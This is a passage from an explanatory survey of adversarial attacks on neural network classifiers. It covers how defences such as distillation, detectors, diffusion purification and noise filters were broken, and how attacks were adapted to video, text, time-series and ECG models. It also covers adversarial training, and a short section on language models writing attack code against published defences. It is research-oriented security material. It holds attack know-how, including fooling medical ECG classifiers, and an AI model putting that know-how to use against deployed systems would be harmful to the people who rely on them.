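A high temperature (T) evens out the probabilities. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, T = 1 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while T = 100 gives roughly a third each. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, labels the training images with that network's probabilities, and trains a second network on those labels at the same temperature. The defender then uses the second network at T = 1.

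Distillation reduced the saliency-map attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues thought it had produced a smoother classifier, whose output changes less when the image changes. They found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

The tiny gradients were a side effect of the temperature. At T = 100, a network can give confident answers only by making its logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

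Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 200, 100 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the probability of cat is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ below 1, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to exactly 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the cat logit is this probability minus 1, so it becomes zero and the attacker's gradient vanishes. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't move any decision boundary, so every adversarial example still fools the network.

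Carlini and Wagner adapted the saliency-map attack to distilled networks by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax, which restored the gradient, and by simplifying the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against a distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. It succeeded only 86% of the time against an undefended network, but they had tuned it for distilled networks.

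Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attack needed no such repair. They report that it succeeded on every image in all three norms, and that the temperature had no effect on the size of the changes (correlation −0.05). Distillation did help slightly on CIFAR-10, where the average ℓ2 change rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but that is still less than three brightness levels per pixel value. High-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network also transferred to the distilled one.

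Attacks that already existed could have exposed the problem. If the attacker wants the answer "truck", the derivative of the loss with respect to the truck logit is the probability of truck minus 1, which is almost exactly −1, the largest magnitude it can have. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) accordingly reports that distillation can't stop targeted attacks, including some that are simpler and older than the Carlini–Wagner attack. However, dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

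According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), some inventors of the failed defence later revised the procedure to avoid the vanishing gradients, and stressed that the defender never has to generate adversarial examples.

### Ten detectors

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second stage of training to separate clean from adversarial images. The others applied statistical tests, or blurred or randomised the input.

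They tested each detector against an attacker who doesn't know it exists and one who knows everything about it. Where only the second attacker succeeded, they added a third, who knows the type of detector but has to train a copy and rely on attacks that fool the copy also fooling the original.

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to an MNIST classifier and trained it on adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the images that the Carlini–Wagner attack produced for the original network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the retrained network, it succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change to the images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

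Zhitao Gong and colleagues had kept the detector separate, so the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one classifier with an extra class, whose logit is

(d + 1) · max_j z_j

where d is the detector's output, positive when it flags the image. If the largest ordinary logit is 2 and d is 0.5, the extra class gets 3 and wins. If d is −0.5, it gets 1 and loses. An image that this combined network puts in an ordinary class has therefore also passed the detector. The attack again succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, neither detector worked even against an unaware attacker, since catching 70% of adversarial images meant rejecting 40% of clean ones.

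Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against attacks designed for them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner found that attacking with the most obvious loss function often made a detector look far stronger than it was. They also warned against testing only on MNIST, where defences tend to do better than on photographs.

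### Three ways to hide a gradient

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described three forms of gradient masking, and a way to overcome each, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

Broken gradients come from a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification, in the hope of erasing small changes. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker's gradient is zero too. The countermeasure is to round as usual on the forward pass, but to replace the rounding step with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If g is the defence's step and f the network, the simplest stand-in treats g as if it returned its input unchanged:

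∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

For the edge detector in the first section, this gives the kernel as the gradient. A pixel value of 119 rounds to 112, but raising it by 2 makes it round to 128, so the network receives a change of 16. The defence removes many small changes but magnifies others, and the attacker only has to find the ones it magnifies. When the step changes the image more drastically than rounding does, the attacker can train a small network to imitate it and use that network's derivatives.

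JPEG compression involves rounding of this kind, and several early defences relied on it. Evans, Jandu and colleagues point out in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) that compression can help only if it comes after the attack. When they compressed the images first, one-step attacks reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 8.5%, compared with 23.4% without compression. They say the attack budgets were identical, but their default settings list twice the budget for the one-step attack on compressed images, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

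Randomness can also mask the gradient. If a defence randomly resizes the image or switches off random units, the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker gets around this by averaging the gradient over many runs at every step. This method, called expectation over transformation, was also used to make the 3D-printed turtle.

Gradients can also vanish or explode, as they do with distillation or when a defence runs a long loop to clean the image before classifying it. Backpropagation through hundreds of steps multiplies hundreds of derivatives, and the product can become too small or too large to guide the attack. The attacker can then reformulate the problem, for example by searching directly over the images the loop can produce.

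Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to below 10%. The seventh, which replaced each digit with the closest image that a generator network could produce, kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not mask gradients trained the network on adversarial examples.

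The paper also lists signs that an attack is probably broken: a repeated attack does no better than a single-step one, a white-box attack does no better than a black-box one, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.

Designers quickly applied these lessons and began to include adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence, in their own papers. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, although nearly all had already undergone some adaptive evaluation. One defended network kept only the largest activations in each layer, which made its output jump constantly as the image changed. Tramèr's group estimated a smoothed gradient from many random points near the image and used it to reduce the network's accuracy from about 50% to under 1%.

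No single technique broke all thirteen defences. The group usually identified the component that each defence depended on and built the simplest loss function that would defeat it. Many of the original evaluations had instead used complicated attacks that were hard to optimise. Designers also have little reason to keep looking for a stronger attack once their own fails.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

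In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed test that anyone could run without tuning. It applies four attacks to each image, and the image counts as correctly classified only if none of them makes the network misclassify it.

1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops improving, continuing from the best image so far. It uses the cross-entropy loss.
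2. The same method with a loss based on ratios of logits, aimed at several wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, much as DeepFool does.
4. The Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

The second attack is a direct answer to distillation. In its untargeted form, the loss is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For a cat with logits 2, 1 and 0, this is −(2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = −0.5. With logits of 200, 100 and 0 it is still −0.5, so a network can't hide its gradient by enlarging its logits.

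Croce and Hein ran the test on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Most of the models' designers had run their own tests with PGD, using a fixed step size or too few steps.

Later that year Croce and colleagues started RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Its rules exclude three kinds of classifier: those whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, those that use randomness when they classify, and those that run an optimisation loop for each image. These features usually make the standard attacks fail without making adversarial examples rarer. A fixed test can't measure such defences reliably, so their exclusion doesn't mean they are useless. When someone finds a stronger, adaptive attack on an accepted model, RobustBench records that result too.

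AutoAttack is a minimum standard for testing a defence. Its four attacks are public, so a designer can tune a defence to resist them, even unintentionally, by keeping whichever version scores best. It has no loss function for attacking a detector and no differentiable substitute for a new non-differentiable step. It also tests only changes within the stated norm and budget, so a good score is not evidence of robustness to stickers, rotations or larger changes.

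### Purification with diffusion models

Researchers have applied the fixed test to purification, a defence it doesn't suit. Purification uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step. As *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes, the defender adds random noise to the incoming image to mask the perturbation, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, while too much erases the object, and the model may then turn a cat into a convincing dog.

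Weili Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. They reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, higher than that of the best adversarially trained networks at the time.

This figure was too high for two reasons. First, computing an exact gradient requires working back through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory, so Nie's group used an approximation. Second, the added noise changes from run to run, so an attacker has to average over many runs. Later researchers solved the memory problem by storing only the image at each step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass.

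Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, used these exact gradients in a 200-step PGD attack, averaging over 20 runs of the purifier at each step. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 42.20%. The test needs 4,000 passes through the purifier per image, which explains why they used only 512 images. At their measured speed of 12.39 seconds for what appears to be a batch of 32, the forward passes alone would take one GPU about nine days.

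Dou and colleagues also propose a purifier that adjusts an input image until a model trained to fill in hidden patches can reconstruct it well. They tried an ordinary model of this type and one based on diffusion, with and without extra training.

| Version, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | PGD averaged over 20 runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary model | 40.65% | 40.53% |
| Ordinary model, extra training | 47.15% | 45.15% |
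| Diffusion model | 64.97% | 50.57% |
| Diffusion model, extra training | 75.83% | 62.13% |

AutoAttack had exact gradients here too, yet it overstated the accuracy of the diffusion versions by about 14 points, giving 75.83% instead of 62.13%. Dou and colleagues nevertheless use the higher figure to claim that these versions clearly outperform adversarially trained networks, the best of which reached 63.35% in their comparison. AutoAttack measures those networks fairly well because they involve no randomness, so their accuracy should be compared with the 62.13%. That difference is within the margin of error, which is about 4 points with 512 images.

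Even 62.13% may be too high. According to the paper's equations, the purifier adjusts the image by the sign of a gradient, and the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere. The exact gradient therefore leaves out how each adjustment changes with the image. An attacker who replaced this broken gradient with a good approximation might do better.

Nguyen and colleagues use a faster diffusion model with 29 steps, which makes full gradients practical to compute. Their defence takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 47 seconds for the previous best. They report a record accuracy of 44.23% with a budget of 4/255, but this was measured with AutoAttack, and their method deliberately adds more randomness than earlier ones. The gap in Dou's table is a reason to wait for an independent test.

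### Noise filters and undervolted GPUs

Researchers also keep proposing defences that need less computation. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the image and then smooth it repeatedly with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They also train the network with the same noise and filtering. They argue that noise and filtering protect against differently shaped regions of adversarial examples, and should work better together than separately.

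They tested the combination more thoroughly than most, using ordinary AutoAttack, a version that averages over the noise, and their own attack. On a small, adversarially trained WideResNet, the filter raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24% under ordinary AutoAttack but only to 62.36% under the averaging version, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the attack not averaging over the noise.

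Stalder and colleagues' largest network scored 74.32% under ordinary AutoAttack and 73.00% with averaging, while the strongest network they compare it with scored 73.71%. They say that 74.32% would rank second on RobustBench's AutoAttack list, but networks that add noise at test time aren't eligible. They trained theirs with about a tenth as much generated data as the comparison network, so the method may still save computation.

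Some of Stalder and colleagues' other results look like gradient masking. On an undefended network, their main ℓ∞ attack was stronger than a single sign step, leaving 0.2% accuracy instead of 3.5%. With noise and filtering, the main attack was the weaker of the two, leaving 36.5% instead of 33.9%, and averaging over the noise lowered accuracy to 18.9%. They acknowledge that the filter probably masks gradients to some extent, but point out that it still helps against their custom attack, which skips the noise when it computes the perturbation. This is weak evidence for the defence, because in their tests on ten ImageNet classes the custom attack was weaker than the ordinary one on all five networks. On the undefended network, it left 16.1% accuracy instead of 10.9%.

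Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, propose training networks on a GPU with its voltage lowered from 1.03 to about 0.8 volts. The chip then makes occasional arithmetic errors, nearly all in the least significant digits, which may act like mild random noise during training. It also uses 34% to 39% less power. Omidi and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same random seeds at both voltages, and found that those trained at the lower voltage kept higher accuracy under attack. The benefit was smallest for MobileNetV3, the most modern of the three.

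The finished network runs at normal voltage, so neither randomness nor a broken step hinders the attacker. Omidi and colleagues also increased the budget until accuracy approached zero, which is a useful check that the attack works. However, the only attack they describe is PGD with 100 steps. If the arithmetic errors produced larger logits, cross-entropy gradients could shrink as they did with distillation, and the network would seem more robust than it is. AutoAttack's logit ratio and gradient-free attack would detect that, and they would run quickly on networks this small. Omidi and colleagues call their results preliminary.

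### Language models as attackers

Breaking a defence properly often takes an expert days, much of it spent understanding someone else's code. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini examined Sabre, a defence published at a leading security conference, and traced its apparent robustness to a bug. Correcting one line of code reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to zero. Its designers then added a component that contained another bug, and changing one more line defeated that too.

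In 2023, Carlini supplied the ideas for an attack on a defence called AI-Guardian, and GPT-4 wrote all the code. Against this attack, the defence was no more robust than an unprotected network.

AutoAdvExBench, which Carlini and colleagues released in 2025, measures whether a language model can take a published defence with its original code and produce adversarial images that defeat it. The agent that did best on simplified exercises, which have short and tidy code, broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences. Another model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The same mathematical weaknesses occur in both sets, so the real defences are probably harder to break because research code is untidy. Language models have become much better at programming since early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

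## Attacks on video, text and time-series networks, 2017–2026

Gradient-based attacks work on any differentiable network, so researchers soon applied the image methods to other data. They had to decide what counts as a small change for each type. For a photograph, eight brightness levels per pixel is a reasonable limit. A video attacker can also limit the number of altered frames. Text needs a different measure because words have no brightness, and even a tiny change to an electrocardiogram may look wrong to a cardiologist.

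There is much less evidence on attacks against video, text and time-series networks than on attacks against image networks. Most of the measurements described here date from 2017 to 2021. Each research group set its own limit on how much an attack could change the input, and nearly all the networks were undefended. Transformers have since replaced many of these networks in video and text.

### A few frames of a video

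Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, tried to alter as few frames as possible. If E_t is the change to frame t and L is the network's loss, they look for the changes that

minimise λ · Σ_t ‖E_t‖₂ − L

The first term is the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the changes to each frame. A change of norm 5 in one frame adds 5 to the term, while changes of norm 1 in each of 25 frames add 25, although the ℓ2 norm over the whole clip is 5 in both cases. Minimising the term therefore favours concentrating the change in a few frames.

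Their target network applies an image CNN to each frame and passes the results to a recurrent network. They also fixed in advance how many frames the attack could alter in 40-frame clips from UCF-101.

| Frames altered | Clips misclassified | Mean change per pixel |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The changes, apparently measured in brightness levels, are small even in the last row. One frame can affect the whole clip because the recurrent network's running summary carries the error forward. When Wei and colleagues altered only the first eight frames, the network kept mislabelling later, clean frames, although in one of four examples it labelled the last four frames correctly. Perturbations made on one kind of recurrent network fooled other kinds in 82% to 97% of cases, but fooled a network that averages over the frames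 in only 67% to 77%.

In networks with 3D kernels, each temporal kernel spans several frames and later layers combine its outputs, without a running summary. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found in *Just One Moment* that some frames have far more influence than others. They applied repeated gradient-sign steps to one frame of a 32-frame Kinetics clip. I3D was most vulnerable at frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31.

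The network's first layers explain this pattern. The first convolution has a stride of 2 in time and the pooling layer after it has another stride of 2, so only every fourth position is kept. With two frames of padding, those positions are centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on. The kernel covers five frames, whose weights have average sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. The last frame has more than half of the total weight and comes two frames after the centre, so the most heavily weighted frames are 3, 7, 11 and so on.

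SlowFast was most vulnerable at frames 1, 5, 9 and so on, the only ones that enter both of its pathways. The third network, ir-CSN, has no temporal stride in its first layers, and all its frames were about equally vulnerable. The table shows how often attacks on the single most vulnerable frame succeeded in a test on 4,000 videos.

| Network | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
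| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

Hwang and colleagues also rebuilt Wei's attack, and their version fooled I3D on 81% of clips. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it for *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, and their version fooled I3D on only 10% of UCF-101 clips. The two groups used different clips and settings, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the method. Mu's own attack moves pixels slightly as well as changing their colours. Norms exaggerate such small movements, so Mu's group limited the change with a measure of structural similarity instead. Their attack fooled I3D more than 99% of the time with one altered frame.

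A single frame lasts 33 or 40 milliseconds. Hwang and colleagues showed fifteen people pairs of clips and asked whether they looked different. They reported a difference less often for attacked clips than for pairs of identical clips, though they easily spotted the larger changes in still frames. The test used only four source videos.

### Changing the colour of whole frames

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, changed every frame of a video. All the pixels in a frame get the same color shift, which has one value each for red, green and blue. A 90-frame clip for I3D has about 13.5 million pixel values, so the attacker chooses only 90 × 3 = 270 numbers instead of setting each value separately.

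The edge detector from the first section would not respond to such a shift because its weights add up to zero, but a temporal kernel that subtracts the first frame from the third would respond if the shift differed between those frames.

Pony and colleagues penalise both the size of the shifts and how abruptly they change from frame to frame. In one juggling clip, a pattern with an average shift of 7.45% of the brightness range was less noticeable than one with 2.97%, because it changed more smoothly. Patterns computed for individual videos fooled I3D every time, with an average shift of about 1%, or 2.5 brightness levels. They fooled R(2+1)D 93% of the time.

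A single pattern for all videos needs much larger shifts than a pattern made for one video. Pony and colleagues compared their single pattern with random flicker that jumps between the pattern's lowest and highest values.

| Largest shift allowed | Computed pattern, I3D | Random flicker, I3D |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% of the range | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 48.0% |

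The last row allows shifts of 51 brightness levels. At that size, even random flicker changes nearly half of the answers. The computed pattern is clearly more effective than random flicker, but some of its success comes from the size of the disturbance. A version that works from any starting frame succeeded on 83.1% of clips.

Pony and colleagues also played patterns through a coloured LED lamp while a camera filmed the room. In one recording, I3D classified ironing as drawing while the lamp flickered. The example videos show that the attack can work in a room, but not how often it does. The researchers acknowledge that people can see the flicker of the general-purpose pattern. Viewers in Hwang's test also noticed flickering easily.

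### Swapping characters

A gradient step on an image produces another image, but this doesn't work for text. Moving a word's vector slightly usually gives a point that belongs to no word, and there is no character one tenth of the way from "a" to "b". An attacker has to replace one symbol with another. The natural limits on an attack are the number of symbols changed and the requirement that a reader still understands the text in the same way.

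Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to choose the jump. The network receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated rise in the loss L is

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

Suppose the text has a "d" at some position, and the derivatives of the loss there are 0.1 for "d", 0.9 for "P" and −0.3 for "t". Swapping in "P" should raise the loss by 0.8, and swapping in "t" should lower it by 0.4. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible swaps. One backward pass estimates the effect of every swap, whereas trying each one would take 13,800 forward passes.

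The estimate assumes that the loss is linear over the whole jump, which is only roughly true. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and keeps the ten most promising sequences of swaps. It can also insert and delete characters, which it treats as a series of swaps because the later characters in the word shift position. To avoid changing the meaning, it rejects a swap that produces another word in the vocabulary.

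Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. It has 1,000 convolutional kernels, each six characters wide, followed by a recurrent network. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto made the classifier label the story science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. The attack could alter up to 10% of the characters and needed 4.18% on average.

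They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked texts. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that the success rate covers only texts the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 91.7% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| With random character swaps | 91.4% | 95.6% | 4.0% |
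| With noise added to character vectors | 92.0% | 87.4% | 11.6% |
| With HotFlip swaps | 92.4% | 69.3% | 28.3% |

Training on real swaps worked best and slightly improved accuracy on clean text, but the network still failed on most attacked texts. To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose all the training swaps from a single backward pass, which produces a weaker attack than the step-by-step search used in testing.

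People had little trouble with the altered stories. In a test with 600 texts, half of them altered, participants' median accuracy was 87.49% on clean stories and 85.71% on altered ones.

### Swapping words, and whether the meaning survives

Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer, so attacks that swap words need stricter rules to preserve meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked Kim's convolutional sentence classifier, they required the old and new words to have similar vectors and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps per review, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

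Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which searches more widely and needs no gradients:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct class falls. Rank the words by this effect.
2. For the most important word, collect likely synonyms from word vectors that had been adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites such as "good" and "bad" apart.
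3. Discard candidates with a different part of speech, or that make the sentence too different according to a separate language model.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the correct score most and go on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues fooled a convolutional classifier, a recurrent one and BERT, a transformer trained on large amounts of text. Human judges who labelled film reviews altered to fool the recurrent network agreed with the original labels 92% of the time.

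Other evaluations have been less favourable. In *AdvExpander* (2020), three people labelled each of 200 TextFooler examples from a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Their accuracy fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) found through surveys that synonym attacks often changed the meaning or made readers suspicious, and that stricter limits helped. But raters in *Elephant in the Room* (2020) judged TextFooler the best of the attacks they compared, and in one setting found its sentences slightly more fluent than the originals.

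In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human ratings of individual word swaps with a probability calculation. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the examples from four attacks do not preserve the original meaning.

This figure is compatible with Jin's 92%, because the two studies measure different things. An altered text often contains several swaps. If each kept the meaning with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, five swaps would all keep it only 8% of the time. But a film review with one badly chosen word can still be obviously negative. Its true label is then unchanged, so many altered reviews are valid adversarial examples. When two questions are compared, the correct answer depends on their exact meaning, so a poor synonym is more likely to change it.

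The quality of the word swaps also affects defences. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, training on TextFooler's examples lowered a model's accuracy, while training on examples made under stricter limits did not. Hauser and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks on BERT to below 5% by training on similar swaps and adding a processing step afterwards, but they did not test a convolutional network. Robin Jia and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers, including a convolutional network, with interval bounds, a method of proving robustness. Their best result on film reviews was 75% accuracy under a synonym attack, compared with 8% after ordinary training.

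### Time series and heart traces

Sensor readings are ordinary numbers, so the image attacks need almost no adaptation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues attacked a residual network with nine one-dimensional convolutional layers on all 85 UCR datasets. They allowed each time step to change by up to 0.1, about a tenth of the standard deviation of most series in the archive.

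One gradient-sign step lowered accuracy by 43.2 points on average, and repeated steps lowered it by 56.9. On measurements of French and Spanish hams, repeated steps reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%. The same altered series also lowered the accuracy of a second convolutional network, one without residual connections, by 38.2 points with one step and 42.8 with repeated steps.

Short series were harder to attack. The shortest, in a set of Italian electricity records, have 24 values, and the example that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues show needed a change of 0.3. The linear argument first made for adversarial images predicts this, since the largest possible change in the score grows with the number of inputs. With the same weight size and the same limit on the change to each value, an attacker can change the score about 21 times as much in a series of 500 values as in one of 24.

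Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that a fraudster could pass off cheap Robusta coffee beans as Arabica, but only by altering the beans' spectrum after the instrument had measured it. The group did not ask anyone whether the altered series looked normal. This gap matters most where an expert also checks the data.

Han, Hu and colleagues consulted experts for *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), which *Nature Medicine* published in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. They attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that classifies heart recordings of 9 to 60 seconds as normal, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm or noise. The network was about 88% accurate.

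Ordinary PGD moves each value up or down by a fixed step, which leaves square-edged jumps that no heart produces. Han and colleagues smoothed the perturbation with convolution:

x_adv = x + (1/m) Σ θ ∗ K_i

Here θ is the raw perturbation, ∗ is convolution, and the K_i are m = 5 bell-shaped kernels, 5 to 19 time steps wide. The smoothing keeps gradual changes in θ but nearly cancels rapid ones, such as neighbouring values that alternate between 10 and −10. They then ran PGD on θ so that the attack took the smoothing into account.

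The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the recordings the network had classified correctly, which would reduce the network's accuracy to about 23%. Two clinicians examined 250 pairs of original and altered traces and judged that both traces belonged to the same class in an average of 246.5 pairs. When asked to tell altered traces from originals, they were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smoothed version, compared with 50% for guessing.

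In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists likewise gave every altered trace the same label as its original. They based their diagnoses on the intervals between peaks and took the changes, most of which were in the troughs, for instrument noise. Han and colleagues suggest that networks would be more robust if they relied on coarse features such as the interval between beats.

The attack requires unusual access. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledge that a hacker would struggle to repeat the attack on data from a real device. Someone who can already alter a stored recording, for example to support a false insurance claim, would not have that problem.

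Researchers have since proposed defences for electrocardiogram (ECG) classifiers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input, and *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* combines networks trained to use different features, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all.

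## Training on adversarial images, 2014–2026

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences in 2018 and found that only two did not mask gradients. Both used adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, point out that every competitive model on RobustBench now relies on this method. It takes far more computation than ordinary training and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

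### Single-step training

Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training in 2014, in the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. At each training step they attacked the current network with one sign step, then minimised the average of the losses on the clean and the altered image:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), y)

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this cut their maxout network's error on such altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

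It was still unclear whether the network would withstand a stronger attack. In 2017 Madry's group trained the same wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under one sign step | Under PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

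The network trained on one-step examples classified such examples more accurately than clean images, but it misclassified every PGD example. One reason for the higher accuracy is that the one-step attack computes the gradient with the correct label, so the pattern it adds depends on that label. A network trained on many such patterns can learn to recognise the label from the pattern. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio named this effect label leaking in 2016.

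The network can also mask its gradient. In the two-pixel example from the PGD explanation, a full sign step raises the loss by only 0.2, while another change within the same budget raises it by 1.4. Single-step training measures only the 0.2, so the network can reduce its training loss by curving the loss surface in this way near each image, without removing the adversarial examples.

In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter got single-step training to work by starting each step from a random point within the budget. Their CIFAR-10 network reached about 45% accuracy under PGD after six minutes of training. But if the step is too large or training goes on too long, accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse to almost zero.

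### Training against PGD

Madry's group described adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner problem is the attacker's, to find the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is the defender's, to find weights for which even that worst loss is small. In practice, training repeats four steps:

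1. Take a mini-batch of training images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on each image. Madry's group used seven steps of 2 brightness levels, with a budget of 8.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss.

The fourth step treats δ as a constant, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this when δ is the worst change. PGD finds only a good approximation, so the theorem supports the step but does not guarantee that it is valid.

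For a linear classifier, one sign step finds the worst-case perturbation exactly. It lowers the correct class's score by ε Σ|wᵢ|, so adversarial training in effect subtracts this penalty from the score before computing the loss. A weight is worth keeping only if it adds more to the score than the ε|wᵢ| an attacker can remove through it.

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training comes from the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure this computation in forward passes. An ordinary training step takes about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Ten PGD steps take 20, because each requires a forward pass and a gradient for the image alone. The other calculations add seven with the loss that most researchers now use, which brings the total to 27, nine times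 that of an ordinary step.

Madry's group found that network capacity also affected accuracy. Their wide network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), compared with 79.4% and 43.7% for the narrower one.

### The TRADES loss

Robust error has two parts. In the first section's example, the robust error of 50% consists of the 5% of images that the network gets wrong anyway and the 45% that it gets right but that lie too close to a decision boundary. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed a loss called TRADES with one term for each part:

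L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

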